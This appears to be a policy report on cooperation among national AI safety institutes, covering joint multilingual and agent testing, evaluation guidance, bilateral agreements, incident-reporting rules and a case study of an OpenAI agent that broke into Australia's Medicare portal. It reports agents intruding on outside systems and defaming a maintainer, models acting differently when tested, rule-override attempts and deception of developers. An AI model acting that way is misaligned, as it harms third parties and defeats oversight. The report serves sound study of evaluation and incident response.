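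A year later the members met in San Diego and narrowed their work to the science of measurement. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as Network Coordinator on 9 December 2025. British officials attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name suited the Americans, who had dropped "safety" from their institute's title six months earlier, though no member gave that as a reason.

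The United States remained active in the Network. Its testing centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft guidance on automated testing shaped much of what the members agreed there. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the centre says it aims to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence". It also intends to use the Network to advocate for American interests, and these aims make it hard to include China.

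AISI listed the same ten members when they met in Seoul in July 2026, so the Network had not grown in 20 months. China and India are the most notable non-members. The members planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but India did not join. China has no central testing institute, so it would have to decide whom to send.

The Network has tested models in Mandarin, Cantonese, Hindi and Telugu without an institute from China or India, which affects the tests. Australia ran some of the Mandarin tests, and Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese ones. Both countries have many fluent speakers, but the Canadians found that testing in another language requires more than fluency.

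### Three joint exercises

The members ran three joint exercises in their first nine months, each more ambitious than the last. All three were meant to improve testing methods rather than to judge whether a model was safe.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards across languages; cybersecurity | Agents that might leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks |
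| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Several open and closed models, all anonymised |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 in the strand on leaks and fraud |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, plus cybersecurity tests | About 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools, plus two cybersecurity benchmarks |
| Who ran the tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore in all languages, with reruns by Australia and Japan; Britain for cybersecurity | Singapore led on leaks and fraud; Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests |

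The models are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. The causes of disagreement are still worth knowing, because any two institutes that compare results will encounter them again.

In the November 2024 exercise, teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly to test the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the tests were probably saturated, meaning that strong models all score near the top. This mattered little because the purpose of the exercise was to see how three institutes could run the same tests together.

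On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the American team's. The gap of 6.5 points was far larger than the margins of about half a point that the British and American teams reported. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples, the same ones in two cases, and asked it to reason step by step. The teams then shared their code and read one another's transcripts. They traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and to output parsing, the rule a program uses to find the model's final answer. A model can solve a problem and still lose the mark if the limit cuts it off before it gives the answer, or if the program picks out the wrong number. After the corrections, Singapore's figure was 96.2 and the widest gap was 1.6 points.

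The results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, were harder to reconcile. Britain's team got 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the American team 82.7. These are F1 scores, which combine precision P (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall R (how much of the correct answer the model gives) in the formula 2PR/(P + R). If the correct answer is two words long and the model writes four words that include both, P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67, so a correct but wordy answer loses marks. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two used basic ones. Debugging could not close the 9.4-point gap because nobody had made a mistake. A government that received only one of the scores would not have known that the teams had tested the same model under different conditions.

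### Tests in other languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. Singapore's institute started with 699 English prompts covering privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The members translated all or part of this set into nine languages. Another AI model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and human speakers of each language checked its verdicts and overruled it when they disagreed.

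On average, the human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against attempts to override a model's rules, where the rate in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili fell to around 50 per cent for at least one model. On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages.

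The automated judge was less reliable than a single overall score would suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Often the model began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what condition the hair needed to be in and suggested getting legal advice. The judge accepted the response because of the warnings, but a human reviewer rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead.

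Canada's institute had a different problem with Cantonese. It translated the prompts into the Hong Kong dialect but judged the responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer worked as tests. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada at the start of 2016, and helping to copy the poem would therefore not have been illegal there. Two institutes can agree on a prompt, a model and a scoring method and still disagree about whether the response was harmful, because their laws differ.

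In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, France supplied a benchmark it had developed for internal use, and Britain's institute ran about 130,000 samples from it on Mistral Large, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This exchange was unusual, as the other materials were mostly public and anyone could download the models. Sharing an internal test takes more trust because it could leak. The members also agreed on prompts in advance this time, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

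### Tests of agents

Agents were harder to test than chatbots. In the July 2025 exercise, institutes had to translate the agents' software tools as well as the tasks, and decide whether to translate the tools' names. They also had to judge what an agent did during a task, because a test that checked only the outcome would pass an agent that planned to leak a customer's data but failed when a tool broke.

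According to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, agents passed about 40 per cent of the safety tasks in English, and the best result in any language was about 57 per cent. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time and were too lenient in most languages. Some of the best results in the earlier chatbot tests reached 99 per cent, but those tests used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to agents being less safe.

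The cybersecurity strand divided the work more fully than before. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran the same baseline tests to check that their set-ups matched. Each then varied different settings, and institutes from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU analysed the transcripts. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. The reviewers found that agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, but a foreign government that saw only the pass rate might have blamed the model for faults in the test.

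### The missing American participant

The published lists of participants in the February and July 2025 exercises do not include the United States. Vij and colleagues omit it, as do the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and its page on the agent tests, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). However, the original summary of the February exercise credits the United States with "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity tests. The United States therefore seems to have played a small part in February and no recorded part in July.

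None of these accounts gives a reason, but the timing suggests a political one. A week after the Network's launch, Hersey (2024) reported doubts about the American institute's future in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, and the US government changed in January 2025. However, staffing or a preference for other work could also explain the gap, and the United States returned to host the members in December 2025.

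The other members ran their largest testing exercise when the United States, which founded the group, was not listed as a participant. They could do this partly because most of the models and benchmarks were public. A joint test of unreleased American models would have been much harder to organise without the US government.

### The July 2026 best practice document

Before the Seoul meeting, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first full guidance document. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another model grades the responses, and assumes that evaluators will use existing tests. The guidance builds heavily on NIST's draft AI 800-2.

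Evaluators should first write down why they are testing, then define the construct (the specific ability they want to measure) and explain why the chosen test measures it. For example, a multiple-choice quiz on computer security may show what a model knows about attacks without showing whether it can carry one out. Evaluators should also check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard and that its questions are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

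To make results comparable, the members say evaluators should always grade responses the same way. Evaluators should also use the same prompts and settings if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions, but these can differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. By this standard, the differences in the 2024 reading test were acceptable as long as each institute stated what it was trying to measure.

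Evaluators can most easily fool themselves during capability elicitation. If they keep adjusting a prompt until the score on a set of questions rises, the final score partly reflects how well the prompt fits those questions. The document therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. Evaluators shouldn't look at the last set until they have finished tuning.

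This protection makes the final result less precise because it leaves fewer tasks for the final measurement. A test with 200 tasks might be divided into 4 for experiments, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final result. If a model completes a share p of n tasks, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that completes 30 per cent, that is about 3.2 points with all 200 tasks but 6.8 points with 46. A government that restricts models above 25 per cent could not be confident whether this model exceeded its limit. The members recognise that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages, and that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning, but most institutes will not have very large tests for the most sensitive subjects.

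Logging lets others check the work. Evaluators should record the model's inputs and outputs, the automated judge's reasoning, the exact version of the model and code, the company that served the model, and all the settings. They should also label trial runs so that nobody mistakes them for the final run. The 2024 teams found the cause of their maths gap because they had kept such records and were willing to share them.

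The remaining advice is about finding errors. Models may look up answers online or exploit a flaw in the test. They may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and they may notice without saying so. A provider can serve a degraded version of a model without telling the evaluator. The document recommends reading transcripts, starting with small runs, and checking automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample.

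The document covers only part of what governments need. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most questions specific to agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and how to interpret results. Governments worry a great deal about these subjects. Without guidance on interpretation, two institutes could for now follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether it was alarming. The members had run a joint exercise on agents a year earlier, and AISI reports that they will turn to agents next.

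### What the members left open

In February 2026 the members published five questions on which they had not agreed. By July, three institutes had each offered an answer to one of them, each in its own name. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to run light tests before expensive ones. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a complete AI system, including how to build realistic environments and how to measure both what the system achieves and how it achieves it.

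Canada's institute addressed what evaluators should share, which is the most important question for linkage. It favours openness except for hazardous test data and ways to get round safeguards. Publishing these details could help someone cause harm, and developers could end up training on them, which would spoil the test. These are much weaker reasons to withhold the details from a trusted government, so the Canadian position is compatible with a public report and a fuller confidential version for partners. It does not determine who those partners should be.

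No member has yet published an answer on whether evaluators should base tests on explicit theories of how an ability could lead to harm, or on how flexible report templates should be. A common template would make it much easier for one institute to use another's results.

### Agreements between pairs of governments

Some bilateral links are older than the Network. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 that their institutes would work together on evaluations. By that November, the institutes had jointly tested a model from Anthropic. Their later work included a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the Network's guidance recommends. Even this partnership did not protect British access to new models in autumn 2026.

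Canada and Britain announced an AI partnership in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. The two governments published the same text, Britain in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) and Canada in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The text covers standards, information sharing and technical cooperation, but the commitments vary in strength.

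In the strongest commitment, the governments "will enhance" their arrangements for sharing information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its channels already have cleared staff and rules on who may see what, which would take years to build under a new agreement between testing institutes. But these channels are designed to restrict circulation, so evaluators could receive a warning that they are not free to discuss with a developer or another institute.

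The technical commitments are looser. The two sides will set up regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. On standards, they want to enable recognition of suitable security practices. Both could eventually accept the same way of protecting a model from theft, for instance. The commitment on standards does not oblige either side to accept the other's test of a model.

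Australia has similar agreements with Britain and Canada. MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026) reports that the British-Australian agreement of May 2026 covers information about advanced AI, collaboration on testing and staff exchanges. The Australian Government's memorandum with Canada provides for the exchange of methods, tools and evaluations. Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed the two agreements, so they mainly describe work it hoped to do.

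Britain's newer European agreements are weaker. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* describes a joint statement on research, testing and standards, but Germany was still planning its own institute. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers who met on 12 November 2026 committed only to "explore" cooperation, including sharing best practice on testing. ITPro's *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* reports that Britain and the EU plan a digital partnership for 2027 that could include AI safety, but the details are not settled.

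The following table classifies these arrangements by the six degrees of linkage, based on what the parties have done or clearly committed to do, not what they have agreed to explore.

| Arrangement | Highest degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | Shared methods | Joint exercises and common guidance, though only for some kinds of test |
| United States and Britain | Probably exchange of confidential results | Joint testing of a company's model, which is difficult without sharing unpublished findings |
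| Britain and Canada | Shared methods, moving towards exchange of confidential results | Joint work in the Network and a commitment to use Five Eyes channels |
| Britain and Australia; Australia and Canada | Shared methods | Joint work in the Network, with agreements to exchange information on testing |
| Britain and Germany | Contact | A joint statement, with the German institute still to come |
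| Britain and Norway | Contact | Ministers will stay in touch and explore the rest |

The Network has also made some progress towards a common vocabulary. Its guidance defines terms such as "capability elicitation" and "refusal". But according to a footnote, others use "benchmark" for what the members call an "evaluation", so anyone using a result from another country needs to check even what "evaluation" means there.

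The closest of these links mostly join countries on different continents. Britain reached an agreement with Canada more than two years before its statement with Norway, a neighbour and military ally. This counts against the prediction that links form first and deepest within regions. Technical capability explains some of the difference, since Canada had an institute early and Germany did not. But capability alone does not explain the choice of Five Eyes channels, because Japan, Singapore and France also have capable institutes. That choice fits the Five Eyes members' older habit of keeping one another's secrets. Regional security theory allows for long friendships, but it predicts that the most important ones will be nearby.

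### No substitute for a national test

No government appears to have accepted another's evaluation in place of its own, and none of the published agreements requires it. Under the American request to developers in autumn 2026, a US review came ahead of the British one, but neither replaced the other. After Washington relented, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government to assess them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* how durable this access was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

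One reason is that there is often no required test for a foreign result to replace. Recognition saves effort when both governments require a test before a product can be sold, as they do with medicines. But most government testing of AI is voluntary, and a poor result doesn't automatically keep a model off the market. AISI would gain little from formally accepting an American result if it could read the result and test whatever the Americans had missed.

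Many countries without their own institute were eager to learn from AISI after it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A government that follows British findings because it cannot test models itself depends on Britain in practice, but it has not given up any testing of its own and has no right to receive future results.

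European law offers a more likely route to recognition. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal and external validity, meaning that the test is sound and that its results hold in real use. The Network's guidance addresses many of the same points and refers to these requirements. An evaluator who followed the guidance could probably use much of the same evidence in the UK and the EU. That would be interoperability, but the EU's AI Office would still decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough.

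## Linking incident reporting and response

Governments cannot rerun an incident the way an institute can rerun a foreign test whose result it doubts. Most of the evidence sits in the developer's logs and on the victim's servers, where no other government can see it, so governments can help one another only after somebody reports what happened. The EU, California and China require some reports by law, and New York will from January 2027, but their laws differ on which events must be reported. Outside the EU, none of these laws appears to provide a way for a report to reach another country's government.

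### Who must report, and to whom

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Can it go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The authority where the incident happened, or the AI Office for some systems | Yes, to regulators with a confidentiality agreement |
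| EU Code of Practice | The same kinds of harm, from the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office | As above |
| California, SB 53 | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the urgent cases | The law mentions only state and federal bodies |
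| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a large developer's model | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No known route |
| China, cybersecurity rules | A serious cybersecurity incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | The CAC's offices, or sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure | No known route |
| US federal rules | No general duty for AI safety incidents | None | CAISSI and an NSA centre take voluntary reports | No known route |

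The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the duty's first aim, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns before they spread. However, the duty mostly applies once harm has already happened. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect.

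By then the EU had amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the general start date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. Those provisions include the rules on high-risk systems, which start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 therefore seems to be in force but to apply to very few systems.

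The Omnibus also changes who receives some reports. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a company that builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on that model will usually report to the AI Office. The Office must inform the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. For example, if an American company with a representative in Dublin sells a hiring tool built on the company's own model, and the tool harms applicants in Poland, the AI Office would have to inform Ireland. The clause doesn't itself require anyone to inform Poland.

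Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets out how its signatories should do so. The Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the European AI Board, where every member state has a seat, is also tasked with contributing to cooperation with authorities outside the EU. These provisions permit a link with another regime, but it still has to be negotiated.

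California's law is much narrower. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the law's incident categories combine a particular cause with a particular harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

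China's reporting deadlines are the shortest, but they come from cybersecurity rules and apply to the organisation that runs the affected network. They may not cover a chatbot that harms its users without disrupting a network. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI among the risks the state prepares for. Such plans guide how officials respond and set no reporting deadline for developers.

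These duties differ in who must report, which matters for incidents that cross borders. The European and American state laws mostly rely on the developer, who may know what its model did but not what harm followed, while the Chinese rules rely on the victim, who may not know that an incident occurred.

### Two attempts at a common format

Governments that want to exchange incident reports need to ask for roughly the same facts. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. They cover what happened, what harm followed and to whom, where the system was used, and what is known about the model and its data.

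The European standards body ETSI followed in March 2026 with the AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE). ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a small machine-readable record that gives the location of a collection of incident reports, whom to contact about it and who may use it. Any connected server can host the records, so no central body has to run the system. ETSI borrowed this design from a decentralised scheme for numbering software vulnerabilities. A second part provides a form for the incident itself, which follows the OECD's structure, and a third deals with security. ETSI's work therefore complements the OECD's, which mainly set out what incident reports should cover, by specifying how computers should find and transmit them.

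ETSI found that people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI security need different information about an incident. Its AICIE standard also had to serve independent collectors of incidents, governments with their own databases, and companies that sell AI. A decentralised design lets all of them take part without agreeing on much. This makes the standard easy to adopt, but two governments could both use it and still be unable to compare their reports.

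None of the laws above requires either format. ETSI reports substantial interest from the European Commission, but the Commission's draft guidance came with its own reporting template. A developer could therefore report the same event on the Commission's form in the EU and on a different form in California.

Governments that share a reporting form would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which harm occurs, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to one. An agent that breaks out of its limits but does no damage is a hazard in the OECD's terms, while American agencies would call it a control incident. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, also includes alleged harm and near misses. If one government reports only incidents and its partner expects hazards too, the partner may take a lack of reports to mean that no hazards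 have occurred.

### Eight gates

Reports also have to reach other governments, but only when those governments need them. Gomez and colleagues reviewed the European and Californian rules, along with practice in health, finance, aviation and other fields, and found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs more than a national response. They proposed a flowchart with three outcomes. Escalation mobilises an international response, an alert passes on information or offers support, and a discarded incident goes no further internationally. In the April 2026 version, an assessor works through eight gates.

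1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor answers yes or no and records how confident the answer is. A confident no ends the process. If the evidence is weak, the incident stays in while somebody looks for more.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, unlike the EU AI Act, which leaves out military, defence and national security uses.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the loss of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's lack of confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system. Any of these leads straight to escalation, even if no harm has occurred.
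4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause such as the same model, 60 for a shared way of using AI, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. The assessor then judges the incidents together.
5. How serious is the harm? The first step is to place it in a category, such as physical harm, financial loss or damage to privacy. The second is to rate it on a five-level scale, where Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) leads to escalation.
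6. Does the harm cross borders? Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions leads to escalation. If harm is still spreading across a border, the incident escalates when containing it requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it produces an alert.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in another, even though the incident itself has stopped? If so, it escalates.
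8. Was there a serious near miss? If the event would otherwise have reached Level 4 or 5, and the same failure could affect other developers or countries, it produces an alert.

The third gate is a list of incidents that must always be reported, an approach borrowed from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Such a list speeds up reporting because nobody has to estimate the damage first.

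At the seventh gate, Gomez and colleagues express permanent damage as D, the share of the pre-incident state that nobody can recover, from 0 (complete recovery) to 1 (none). The assessor asks in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and restore the wider social conditions. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for the last two steps, which depend on control. The first decision uses a worst-case estimate. If an agent deletes a hospital's records and the hospital believes it has backups for 90 per cent of them, the worst-case D is 1 until somebody checks the backups, and falls to 0.1 if they are intact.

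The argument for initially rating an incident as severe comes from environmental economics. When harm may be permanent and its extent is uncertain, waiting for better information is useful only while a government can still act on it. A government can stand down after an unnecessary warning, but if it underestimates the damage, it cannot go back and respond earlier.

The sixth gate looks too sensitive as written, because confirmed harm in two jurisdictions is enough to meet it, however minor the harm. If a faulty chatbot cost one customer in Belgium and another in Canada €20 each, a literal reading would send the case to an international response, while substantial harm to many people in one country might not be escalated at all. A duty officer would presumably ignore the first case, but the framework is meant to spare officers from having to improvise.

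### Ten incidents and four blind spots

Gomez and colleagues tested the gates on ten recorded incidents and on variants of each. Five escalated:

- state-backed hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries;
- non-consensual sexualised images that users made with xAI's Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour;
- psychological harm among chatbot users;
- an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence;
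- a network of websites that seeded AI training data with Russian propaganda.

Two of the five incidents produced alerts. In one, a database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed about 1.5 million access tokens before security researchers reported it. In the other, an agent publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The remaining three incidents did not produce alerts: an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI involvement, the Israeli army's reported use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

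Two of the five escalations, the influence campaign and the propaganda network, share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so the test partly counts one operation twice. Gomez and colleagues discarded the Israeli case under a military exclusion, although their second gate excludes no field, and they estimated that it would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. They suggest a way to refer such cases elsewhere. The team chose the incidents to cover difficult types and judged the results itself, so the test is better for finding weak points in the criteria than for estimating how many warnings a government would receive.

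The weak points are more useful than the score. The April version describes three design patterns that cause authorities to miss incidents, and a later, shorter version adds a fourth.

When developers have to report an incident only after harm is confirmed, authorities learn of some of the worst events too late. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights, but it can't see what the thief does with them. California's law does not require developers to report the theft alone.

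Rules that judge each incident separately miss harm that accumulates. Thousands of fake images from the same tool within days may justify a call to another government even when one image does not. California's catastrophe threshold refers to a single incident. The EU AI Act mentions patterns of incidents but has no procedure for finding them.

Legal wording can be hard to apply under time pressure. One test in European law is whether an incident infringed obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, which a court may take years to decide. Officials could agree beforehand on measurable criteria to use instead, such as a set number of people being refused a service.

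The fourth pattern is assuming that an incident has a beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but this did not start on a particular day. The later version recommends setting a baseline and reporting when the figure rises above it. Setting the baseline would require data that mostly only the developers have.

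Detection asymmetry, as Gomez and colleagues call it, underlies all four. For most types of AI incident, the developer sees the danger first and has the least incentive to report it, while the authorities that could judge the harm see nothing. Gomez and colleagues argue that this justifies mandatory reporting. Their argument is good, but it doesn't cover every case. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, which left no signal in any developer's systems.

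### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long a report can take to pass between two friendly countries. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026. Early on 19 June, still 18 June in the United States, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

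The agent found that it could send commands to the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

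| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber agency, and take the portal offline |
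| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 54 days to find the breach, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Australian offices took the last nine days to pass the news to the institute. Each delay had a different cause, so a single remedy would not have removed all three.

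According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to share even partial information, and he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

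KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for technical counterparts. This helps explain why the inbox was chosen, but not why a month passed before anyone used it.

### Which duties would have applied

The duties in the first table probably would not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the European market, and this was an internal agent that entered an Australian server. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the model was unreleased and the breach caused none of the serious harms listed in the AI Act.

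California is the closest case because OpenAI is based there. But nobody died or was injured, and the agent evaded Services Australia's controls. No public evidence suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The federal guidance on control incidents fits the facts best, but it is voluntary, and American agencies issued it in October, after the breach became public. China's rules had no connection with the event. If the portal had been Chinese, its operator would have had only hours to report the breach, but the reporting period could hardly have started before the operator knew about it.

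If the New York, EU and California reporting deadlines had applied, authorities there would have received earlier reports, but no rule would have obliged them to tell the Australian government. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. The Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen 24 days before the email, and California's 15-day deadline 14 days before it.

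### The breach at each gate

The framework predates the Medicare breach, so the application that follows is not one that Gomez and colleagues made or endorsed.

The first two gates are easy to answer, because OpenAI confirmed that its agent caused the breach and no field is out of scope. The third is harder. The incident involved no weapon or stolen model, which leaves the question of whether OpenAI had lost control. The gate's test is whether OpenAI lacked the confirmed ability to intervene. It could presumably have stopped an agent running on its own computers, so by that wording it probably had not lost control. But for almost two months it did not know there was anything to stop, and an assessor who thinks control requires awareness would escalate the case at this gate.

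The fourth gate concerns a pattern, and the outcome depends on it. Considered first on its own, the breach falls far below Level 4 at the fifth gate, because Australian officials rated its impact as low. At the sixth, the harm occurred only in Australia and had stopped. At the seventh, nobody can undo the copying of some files, but aggregate health statistics and file names have no obvious consequences for other countries.

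The remaining question is whether the incident passes the near-miss gate. The portal was separate from Medicare's main systems, so a severe outcome may not have been close. On that view, the incident goes no further. An assessor who gave more weight to what the same agent could have done on a server with patient records would issue an alert, because other developers' agents could fail in the same way.

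If the breach is assessed as part of a cluster and unauthorised access counts as harm, the cluster would escalate at the sixth gate because it reached several countries. OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July, well within the 90-day window for similar behaviour. Information Age reports that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

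In August, only OpenAI could have assembled that cluster. Services Australia saw a single email about a flaw in an old website and rated it on that basis. The ministerial briefing of 18 September called the incident low-impact and found no regulatory implications, which was reasonable for the incident considered alone. The Australian case is evidence of the second blind spot that Gomez and colleagues describe, and it suggests that better training for the officials who receive reports would not be enough to fix it.

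### Where a link could have saved time

A link between governments could have done little about the first 54 days unless somebody had issued a general warning. After the Hugging Face breach, American officials could have told partners that agents in training runs were entering outside systems and described what to look for in server logs. Services Australia might then have found the traces in July or August. This is speculative, because the portal's staff would have had to check an obscure system for a kind of intruder they had never seen.

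The 29-day delay is the clearest opportunity for improvement. If OpenAI had been required to report to a US agency within 72 hours, and that agency had a standing arrangement to tell the affected government within another day, Canberra would have known by 16 August, 25 days earlier than it did. Both steps are necessary. Australia and the United States already exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes, so a channel existed, but no law required OpenAI to provide information for it. Information Age's account of the first nine days after the email mentions no American agency.

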